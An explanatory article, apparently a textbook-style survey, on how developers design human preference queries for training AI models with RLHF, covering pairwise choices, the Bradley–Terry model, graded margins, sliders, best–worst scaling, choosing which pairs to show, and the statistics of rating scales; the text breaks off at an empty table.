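# Designing questions that elicit human preferences about AI outputs: choices, rating scales and example outputs

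## What a preference query contains and how the answers are used

In a preference query, a developer asks a person to judge one or more outputs of an AI model, which are the text, images or other products it gives in reply to a prompt. The person might pick the better of two outputs, rank several, or rate one on a numerical scale. Developers use the answers to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards the outputs that people prefer. The people who answer are called annotators. Most are paid contractors, but chatbot companies also sometimes show ordinary users two outputs and record which one they pick.

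RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and in early 2023 it drew most of the interest in turning raw language models into usable assistants. It is now one of several stages in that work. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) lists three: learning from example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics. Preferences matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style. Other AI models now supply part of the feedback, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

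### From one answer to a trained model

One of Lambert's examples shows why a developer would ask people which output they prefer. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A blunt output tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. A warm output opens with sympathy, suggests one practice run and choosing one or two main points, and then encourages the user to rest. The two outputs give nearly the same advice in different tones. There is no answer key for tone, so the developer shows both outputs to an annotator and asks which is better.

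Suppose the annotator picks the warm one. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, and collects many thousands of such records. The developer uses these to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would value an output. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones. This is most often done with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates the chance of choosing one output over another to the difference in their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that only the differences matter, so adding five to every score would fit the same choices equally well.

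In the last step, the original model generates outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, since otherwise it can drift towards outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model. The reward model replaces the annotators in this step and scores outputs for prompts they never saw. If the query measured something other than what the developer intended, training carries that error over to the new prompts.

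*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this process at OpenAI with a family of models named InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors. Training began with example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect preferences because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise choices. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts and no human answers. Contractors preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The researchers noted that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly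 their contractors and themselves.

### The parts that a designer can vary

An annotator's screen looks much like a web survey. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) uses a four-step account from survey research to describe how people answer. A person understands the question, recalls relevant information, combines it into a judgement, and fits that judgement to one of the options. Each step can fail. For example, the person may understand a word differently from the designer, or find that no option matches what they think. People also take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option.

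A designer can influence these steps through seven parts of the query: the question, the outputs shown, the answer format, the option labels, any anchor examples, the order, and the instructions.

Small changes to a question can change what people are asked to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared two paths through a task. The researchers wrote several candidate questions and voted for "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" People might choose a path that starts well but leads into a trap when answering the second question, but not the first.

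The outputs limit what any answer can reveal. Liu and colleagues give a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on many models, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One output gave only the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but nobody can tell from this one answer which of these differences mattered. Lambert adds that the chosen output is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

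Annotators may choose one output, grade how strongly they prefer it, rank several outputs or give a number. Labels define what the options mean. On a five-point scale that Lambert describes, 5 means "excellent: correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 3 means acceptable but nothing special. Designers disagree about ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered six grades of preference, from one output being much better to the other being much better. They left out a middle option so that annotators would look harder at small differences, and used a seventh option for pairs in which neither output was valid. Ouyang and colleagues had encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

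An anchor example is an output shown at a stated position on a scale to tell people what that position means. In *RADE* (2023), a study of how to score dialogue systems, annotators saw a reference output with its score. They had to rate a new output higher if it was better, lower if it was worse, and the same if there was no significant difference. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), which concerns AI-generated explanations with diagrams, the 20 raters saw anchor examples in a calibration session before they scored anything. They saw one high-quality and one low-quality explanation for each of seven dimensions (properties that outputs have to different degrees), and they discussed borderline cases.

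Order covers which output comes first, which query follows which, and which task the annotator does first. InstructGPT's contractors rated each output alone from one to seven, then ranked the outputs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a search assistant, in which annotators score each output alone for qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare outputs side by side to give an overall preference. In this sequence, annotators make the comparison with their scores already in mind.

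Instructions can reverse an annotator's answer. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor comparing a helpful output that included a risky suggestion with a safe output of little use could have correctly chosen the first for the training data and the second in the evaluation. However, annotators may not absorb long instructions. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know the concept, and advise putting any definition in the question itself.

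### The same two outputs in three formats

The blunt and warm outputs can go into quite different queries. The answers in this table are invented.

| Format | What the annotator sees | Answer | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Both outputs, and the question "Which is better?" | The warm one | This annotator puts the warm output above the blunt one, by an unknown margin. |
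| Rating | Each output alone, and the question "How good is this, from one to ten?" | Warm 8, blunt 6 | This annotator thinks well of both outputs and slightly better of the warm one, as far as the developer can guess what an 8 means to them. |
| Placement with anchor examples | A scale of warmth from one to ten, with a curt example at 2 and a gushing one at 9 | Warm 7, blunt 3 | The two outputs differ clearly in warmth, measured against examples that every annotator saw. |

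The annotator would have made the same choice if both outputs had been terrible and the warm one slightly less so. The rating would show that both were terrible, but another annotator with the same opinion might have written 6 and 4. The placement gives the numbers a shared meaning but answers a different question, so a developer who has only the placements of 7 and 3 does not know whether the annotator would like the model to be warmer or cooler.

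### How much, how good, and what the person wants

A query can ask how much of a property an output has, how good the output is, or what the person wants the model to do. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. An annotator may rate the warmer of two outputs 7 for warmth, judge it the better piece of writing, and still want an assistant that answers at 4 because they dislike being comforted by software. The 4 is the annotator's ideal point, the position on a dimension that a person likes best.

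Some queries measure amount and quality separately. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each output for complexity and verbosity, which are amounts, and separately for helpfulness and correctness. When Ouyang and colleagues tested for toxic text, contractors first scored each output's toxicity from 0 to 2, and later ranked the outputs by how well they followed an instruction to be respectful and plausible. The developers could then see both how toxic the outputs were and how much weight people gave toxicity when ranking them.

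Other queries mix them. For a study on the same family of data that Wang and colleagues used, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) defined verbosity for its annotators as how appropriate the length and level of detail were. An output can therefore do badly on verbosity by being too long or too short, and the developer cannot tell which. The annotators, who earned one cent per comparison, had to pick the output that best fitted a preference they were given, which weighted helpfulness and verbosity equally. Their answers show how they applied that preference, not what they wanted themselves.

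Asking only about amounts and working out the verdict afterwards by rule can give a different result from asking for the verdict directly, even though amounts seem more objective. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared the two methods using simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments, each prohibiting three features. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group saw the code and said directly whether the item broke it. For each code, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 items. The first method produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap between the groups in the share of people whose answers implied a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments,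 and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

The gap remained when the researchers told the first group what the judgements were for, and models trained on the feature answers flagged more violations than people did. The items were photographs and forum comments and the answers were yes or no, so the effect may differ in size for ratings of AI outputs. Still, people seem to describe things more strictly when the description has no consequences. A developer who computes quality from amounts should expect some error of this kind.

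What people want the model to do is harder to determine, partly because the annotator is usually not the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author intended. For borderline cases, they told contractors to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This puts the contractor in the user's place, but the contractor is still choosing between existing outputs and might have wanted neither. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the preferences in their instructions or their own.

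### Reliability and validity

A query is reliable if the same person gives the same answer when asked again. It is valid if the answer measures what the designer meant to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers record no preference at all, and they also give an example of how a query can be reliable without being valid. The word "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who always reads it as informative, when asked which output is more helpful to a panicking user, will consistently pick the one they find more informative. If the developer wanted to know which output would better support someone in distress, those answers don't measure it. Repeating the query will not reveal the problem, because the annotator has a real and stable preference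 for the more informative output.

Agreement between different annotators' answers to the same query has the same limit. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers matched their annotators on only 38 per cent of queries about sentiment and 46 per cent about summaries, where guessing would have given 25 per cent. Low figures like these are a warning, but filtering the answers can raise agreement artificially. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar answers to each query and dropped queries on which even those lay far apart. Such filtering may well remove careless work, but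 it cannot catch a misreading that most annotators share, and it may discard the answer of the one person who read the question as intended.

According to the 2019 project, a model that pleases the same pool of annotators whose answers trained it has fitted their judgements, but this does not show that the judgements capture what the developers care about. Finding that out requires learning how annotators understood the question. Survey organisations test draft questions on people before sending out a questionnaire, sometimes for months, and revise the wording until most people understand it the same way. Eckman and colleagues suggest doing the same with the questions and instructions that annotators read.

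## Asking people to choose between outputs

Developers use pairwise choices more than any other kind of preference query, partly because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparing two outputs is often much easier than writing an ideal one. But a single choice carries at most one bit of information, so developers collect many choices and use a statistical model to turn them into scores.

### From choices to scores

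In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the impression an item makes varies around a typical value, following a bell curve, and that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. One item wins almost every time if the typical values are far apart, but the closer they are, the more often the variation reverses the order, until the choices split almost evenly. The share of choices therefore measures the distance between the items.

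The Bradley–Terry model rests on the same idea but has a simpler formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a person chooses A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

One way to derive the formula is to require that odds multiply. If people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time and B over C 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument for this rule that compares A and C through their results against B. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, which happens 0.75 × 0.75 = 9/16 of the time. C wins if C beats B and B beats A, which happens 1/16 of the time. Other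 results don't count, so A wins nine times as often as C.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. In the example, each gap is ln 3 (about 1.10), so A scores ln 9 (about 2.20) above C. The simplest version of Thurstone's model predicts 91 per cent for the same case, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results. A developer can make either prediction before anyone has compared A with C, then test the 90 per cent figure by asking people to compare them.

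### Training a reward model on choices

Developers train a reward model to make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + e^(r − c))

Here c is the score of the chosen output and r is the score of the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.11 if the chosen output is ahead by 2.20 and rises to 2.30 if it is behind by the same amount. Training therefore changes the scores most where the model scored the rejected output well above the chosen one.

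If 75 of 100 annotators chose A over B, the average loss would be lowest when the gap between their scores is ln 3, because the model then predicts a 75 per cent chance of choosing A. When each pair has only a few answers, the model has to rely on patterns across similar pairs.

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if many of the chosen outputs are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they don't matter.

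### What a choice leaves out

A single choice does not show how strongly an annotator prefers an output. The Bradley–Terry model does produce gaps of different sizes between outputs' scores, but these reflect how consistently people choose, not how much they care. For example, if every annotator prefers an output without a spelling mistake to the same output with one, the best-fitting gap is infinite, even though the mistake is trivial. If half the annotators badly want sympathy and the other half badly want none, the gap between the warm and blunt outputs is zero.

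This can put outputs in the wrong order. Suppose 60 of 100 people would value the blunt output at 7 and the warm one at 6, while the other 40 are panicking and would value the blunt one at 2 and the warm one at 8. The blunt output wins 60 per cent of the choices and gets the higher score, but its average value is 5.0, against 6.8 for the warm one. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on something the developer does not observe, and pairs are a uniform random sample, the model ranks outputs by their average chance of winning, not their average value.

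The scores a reward model learns from people's choices do not show whether an output is acceptable. Outputs with scores of 2.2 and 0 could both be excellent or both be dangerous. A developer also cannot compare scores across prompts, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit the choices equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. A developer who wants to block unacceptable outputs has to ask people separately whether each output is acceptable.

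### Outputs that are good in different ways

The Bradley–Terry model gives an output the same score whichever output it is compared with, which can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose people split evenly between the warm and blunt outputs, and 95 per cent prefer the blunt output to a copy of it with a spelling mistake, which is odds of 19 to 1. Under the model, these odds multiply, so it predicts that 95 per cent of people will also choose the warm output over the misspelt blunt one. But most people who liked the blunt tone would surely put up with one misspelling, so the true share is probably not much above half.

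Thurstone's full equation can handle near-identical outputs because it includes the correlation between the impressions the two outputs make. Those impressions rise and fall together, so even a small difference in quality decides almost every comparison. But a separate correlation for each pair would add an unknown with every observation, which would make the scores impossible to work out. Thurstone therefore assumed that the correlation was the same for every pair, and zero in the simpler versions.

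Setting the correlation to zero also means assuming that one item does not affect how a person sees the other. Thurstone knew this could be wrong, because a judge in a generous mood may think better of both items, and an unusually good item may make the other look worse. He expected the second effect to be slight for complex items such as handwriting. Adding a third, deliberately inferior option (a decoy) can also change which of two items people choose.

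A more serious failure occurs when preferences run in a circle. Consider three outputs that differ in three ways:

| Output | Warmth | Brevity | Quality of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

An annotator who always picks the output that is better in two of the three respects will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the annotator compares each pair equally often, every output wins half of its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. For a given set of comparisons, the scores depend only on how often each output wins, so reversing every choice would give the same scores, and the annotator's consistent rule can't be recovered from them.

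*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that human preferences do form such cycles when different qualities matter most in different comparisons. One response is to give up scores and train a model whose outputs win as often as possible against those of a rival model. In the example, the model would give each of A, B and C a third of the time, because always giving the same output would lose to one of the others. That solves the mathematical problem, but a user who needs good advice would still get the output with the worst advice a third of the time.

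Another response is to ask which qualities mattered. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people make a choice, then see three dimensions that a model infers were important to their decision. Each has a suggested level that they can change. After a moral dilemma, for instance, the suggestion might be that the person values adherence to tradition. This recovers some of the reasons that a bare choice omits, though someone who chose without a clear reason may accept the suggested one.

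Pairwise choices can also hide differences between annotators. An even split on every pair could mean that everyone is undecided, or that two groups have exactly opposite tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that rankings of at least three outputs are needed. If people ranked three outputs, two opposed groups would produce only two orders, one the reverse of the other, while undecided people would produce all six possible orders.

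Some researchers instead give each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the gap between scores. If an annotator with a reliability of 1 would choose the higher-scoring output 75 per cent of the time, one with a reliability of 2 would choose it 90 per cent of the time. This helps with careless annotators, but it treats someone with unusual tastes as unreliable. Liu and colleagues also describe models that estimate separate preferences for each person or group. The developer then has to decide whose preferences the AI model should follow.

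### Asking how much better

Offering answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" is a simple way to learn how strongly someone prefers an output. According to Lambert, most developers who collect these grades keep only which output the person preferred. Those who use the grades have to change the training loss.

Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with a margin, a number that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. Training subtracts the margin from the gap between the reward model's scores for the two outputs, so the chosen output has to be further ahead before the loss becomes small. If an annotator rated the chosen output 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin would be 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

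Wang and colleagues compared this with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade. The table applies the three formulas to four cases, with "slightly better" counting as 1 and "much better" as 3. The gap is the chosen output's score minus the rejected one's.

| Annotator's answer | Gap in the model's scores | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
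| Much better | 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Slightly better | −3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Much better | −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model ranks the outputs correctly but underestimates the difference between them. Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss of 2.13 is high enough to push the model away from a correct prediction. The scaled loss is lower than the margin loss there but higher in the last row, where the model is badly wrong. It also gives slight preferences less influence, which makes sense because annotators make more mistakes about them.

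Both methods need a number for each grade, but annotators say only that "much better" is more than "better", not by how much, so the designer has to guess the spacing. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the grades equally by default. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that weights "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at 1, 3 and 10.

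*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids this guess by recording which of two preferences is stronger, even when they concern different prompts. The model's current gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. Training holds that gap fixed because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by reversing the weaker preference.

The benefit of grades may be modest. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), GPT-4 graded pairs on four levels from "negligibly better/unsure" to "distinctly superior". Using the grades as margins raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.3 points on one test set and 0.9 on another. Those grades came from an AI model, so human grades might add more or less.

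### A slider between two options

A slider lets people express finer differences. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people teach a robot to serve a drink by watching two videos of it and moving a slider towards the one they preferred. The middle meant no preference and either end meant a strong preference.

Researchers can learn from a choice only which option a person values more, but a slider position also lets them estimate how much more. If the person moves the slider 40 per cent of the way to the end, researchers model the difference in value as 40 per cent of the difference that would make that person move it all the way. Some people move the slider to the end for moderate differences and others hardly ever do, so the model has to estimate this threshold for each person. It also includes some random error in where people stop.

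Wilde and colleagues ran two studies, with 18 and 14 participants. Each person answered ten queries per method, and the comparison format let them choose either option or "about equal". Models trained on slider answers predicted ten further answers from the same person significantly better. But participants did not like the resulting robot behaviour significantly more, found the slider slightly harder to use, and did not rate it as more expressive.

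The better predictions are weaker evidence than they look because the main analysis tested them on ten more slider answers, which gave an advantage to the model trained on slider answers. Before they began, participants had also written down their preferences on five factors, such as the drink and the robot's speed, and the learning method used a fixed set of features. Annotators who judge text have no such list of factors and may place a slider less consistently.

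### The best and worst of four

In best–worst scaling, people see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If someone picks A as best and D as worst, we know they prefer A to B, C and D, and prefer both B and C to D. The two picks therefore give five of the six pairwise comparisons, all except B against C.

In *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) used this format to measure how strongly tweets expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness. They made twice as many sets of four as there were tweets, so each tweet appeared in eight sets, and no two tweets appeared together more than once. Three people answered each set, which gave 24 judgements per tweet. The same design for 100 items would have 200 sets. If one person answered each set, the 400 picks would show the order of 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

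An item's score is the percentage of times that people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst. An item picked as best in half of its appearances and as worst in a tenth would score 40. People don't rank the middle two items in each set, but this matters less because those items also appear with different competitors in other sets. To check reliability, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez repeatedly split the answers in two and computed scores from each half. The scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.80 for anger and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the other emotions.

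These figures come from judgments of how strongly short tweets express an emotion, not from preferences between AI outputs. Four long outputs take much more reading and are harder to keep in mind, which could cancel out the savings. The scores are also still relative, so an output that people often pick as best may only have been compared with poor ones.

### Deciding which pairs to show

Many comparisons waste an annotator's time because the answer is obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a choice depends partly on p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the first output. This is 0.25 when both outputs are equally likely to be picked, 0.09 when one has a 90 per cent chance, and about 0.01 at 99 per cent. Liu and colleagues show that the information also depends on how much the outputs differ in the features that the reward model uses. The best pairs are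 therefore quite different outputs that are about equally likely to be picked. Two near-copies are also about equally likely to be picked, but a choice between them would provide little information.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on near-ties, but a predicted near-tie can have two causes. The model may be uncertain about what people prefer, in which case asking helps a lot. Or people may be indifferent, in which case their answers become noisier, as Wilde and colleagues point out. They used a rule that selects queries the model is uncertain about but the person should find easy.

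Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, used a simulation with 100 items to measure how far the number of comparisons could be reduced. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on chess tournaments in which players face opponents with similar results. After each round, it pairs the items with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one is chosen over the other. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, a reduction of about 86 per cent. The simulated judges gave every item a fixed value and chose by a formula close to the one the method assumes, so the reduction could be much smaller with human annotators.

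Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tested a way to choose which outputs to compare, using text from a language model with 70 million parameters. Their method estimates how uncertain each output's score is, then pairs a promising output with either another strong one or one that makes the result hard to predict. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was 59.7 per cent at the best setting, against 56.1 per cent for randomly sampled pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent.

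The larger difference comes from a single run, and the accuracy for random pairs was lower with more data, which suggests that chance played a part. The preference labels also came from another reward model instead of human annotators. But all five settings of the method beat random pairs in both experiments, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on choosing the best setting after seeing the results.

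A practical drawback of adaptive selection is that the developer must process one batch of answers before choosing the next pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) works this way, updating its estimates of output quality as answers arrive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that developers often prepare all comparisons in advance because coordinating annotators is expensive. It studies how to choose good pairs for a fixed number of answers.

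### Test cases written by a language model

Selecting from existing outputs works only if they already include cases that reveal a person's preferences. A language model can write new cases. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In the study, GPT-4 read a person's earlier answers and then wrote another query, which could be a test case to judge, a yes-or-no question or an open-ended question.

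The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then used each person's answers to predict their judgements on new cases. One of the bread cases described someone who could not find work and stole from a large company to feed their family. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions, and some in the article group judged articles from an existing collection.

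GATE predicted people's judgements better than their own written descriptions did in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. GATE's differences from the other methods were statistically significant only for some comparisons on articles and email addresses. On email addresses, test cases were the only GATE queries that predicted judgements significantly better than GPT-4 did with no information about the person. Participants generally found test cases and yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description.

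Concrete cases can help by raising possibilities that people have forgotten or never considered. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". To check whether talking to the model had changed people's views, Li and colleagues compared their later judgements with those of people who had only written a description. They found no such effect.

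The participants judged single cases, but a developer could use the same method to write pairs of AI outputs. If an annotator has chosen the warm output over the blunt one, a language model could write a version that is equally warm but gives worse advice. The annotator's choice between that version and the blunt output would show whether they value the warmth enough to accept the worse advice.

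## Asking people to rate outputs on a numbered scale

Annotators rate each output separately, so ratings can show that both outputs in a pair are bad, which a pairwise choice cannot. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) points out that a developer can turn ratings into a ranking but not the reverse.

Numbers can also help a developer weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that has slightly better style on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but most people would want the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the preferred model, because the choices would be the same however much the medical error mattered.

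Rating also takes fewer judgments when there are many outputs, since ten outputs need ten ratings but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, found that 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, which offer a few ordered options, usually five. Researchers typically average the ratings and call the model with the highest average the best.

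### What an average assumes

If you read a rating scale as ordinal, you use only the order of the numbers, so 4 is better than 3, and 3 is better than 2. If you read it as interval, you also assume that the steps are equal. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) gives the example of a six-point fluency scale. Read as interval, the scale puts "very disfluent" as far from "disfluent" as "slightly disfluent" is from "slightly fluent", but people may not see those two gaps as equal.

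Averaging ratings requires an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. Suppose an annotator uses a three-point scale and gives one model's outputs 2 and 2, and another's 1 and 3. Both models average 2. But if the annotator feels that the step from 1 to 2 is twice as big as the step from 2 to 3, the first model is better, and if the step from 2 to 3 is bigger, the second model is better. The ratings don't show which step the annotator considers bigger. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a review in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales assumed that the steps were equal, and only one gave a reason.

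*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to average ratings. Critics of averaging often recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each person's opinion falls on a continuous scale, that opinions follow a bell curve, and that people give a particular rating, such as a 3, when their opinion falls between two cutoffs. The analysis estimates the cutoffs from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced.

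Averaging the ratings and fitting an ordered-probit model can lead to opposite conclusions. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) compares real ratings of two films, and the two analyses strongly favour different films. In an invented example, opinions of film A average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 3, while opinions of film B average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the cutoffs between star ratings are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, A's average rating is about 3.9 and B's is 4.7. A's average rating is lower because people who love it can't give it more than five stars, but people who dislike it can go down to one. The ordered-probit result also depends on an assumption, because the model infers those very high opinions by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

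Howcroft and Rieser found in simulated experiments that an ordinal analysis of 50 texts detected real differences about as often as an ordinary analysis of 100 texts. They generated the ratings with an ordered-probit model, which gave the ordinal analysis an advantage.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, suggest checking first whether the order of the averages holds across the whole scale. They invent two sets of answers from 100 marines and 100 students to the question of how often they feel sad:

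| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines, first set | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Students, first set | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Marines, second set | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students, second set | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

In the first set, at every point on the scale, at least as many marines as students chose that option or a lower one. The students' average is therefore higher whatever numbers the researcher assigns to the options, provided the numbers rise from "never" to "always". In the second set, the students average 3.62 and the marines 2.75 if the options are numbered from 1 to 5, but more marines than students say they are always sad. Counting "always" as 15 would give the marines the higher average. A developer can run the same check on two models' ratings, though it assumes that all the annotators space the options the same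 way.

### How rounding can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averages can mislead even if every step is equal. They assume that an annotator values each output somewhere between 0 and 5 and rounds up to get a rating. In this example, the annotator rates two outputs from each of two models:

| Model | Values of its outputs | Average value | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
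| X | 2.1 and 2.1 | 2.1 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.9 and 1.9 | 2.4 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |

Model Y is better by 0.3, but X has the higher average rating because rounding added 0.9 to each of X's outputs and only 0.1 to each of Y's. The order reverses when the worse model's extra gain from rounding, here 0.8, is larger than the gap between the models, here 0.3. Rounding adds less than one point to any output, so a reversal is only possible between models whose average values are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such gaps are common, because new systems are often small improvements on old ones. The check that Schnuerch and colleagues recommend would not catch the error, since X's ratings are at least as good as Y's across the whole scale.

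The proof assumes that the annotator rounds up. With rounding to the nearest whole number, X would get 2 and 2, Y would get 3 and 2, and the order would be right. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky chose rounding up because rounding to the nearest number would make the lowest category wider than the others. But if 0.5 were added to every value in the table, rounding to the nearest number would also reverse the order, so any fixed set of cutoffs can produce a reversal.

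The proof does not show how often this happens. Both of X's outputs are just above a cutoff, which is unlikely across hundreds of varied outputs. If each model's values are spread smoothly over a few points, rounding up adds about half a point to both averages, so the difference between them barely changes. Rounding is a greater danger when most outputs are of similar quality, for example when two strong models get almost nothing but fives.

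### A test with GPT-3 stories

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested ratings against an alternative, using four now-obsolete GPT-3 models: ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest. Each of 90 annotators read stories that the models and human writers had produced for five prompts, without knowing which ones people had written. The annotators then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that one writer was better than another. Finally, they rated one story by each writer from one to five.

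The researchers expected people to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human writing to ada's, and to have no preference between the human writing and davinci's. The table gives each result and the significance level it reached.

| Writers compared | Expected | Estimated chance that the first is better | First writer's average rating minus the second's |
|---|---|---|---|
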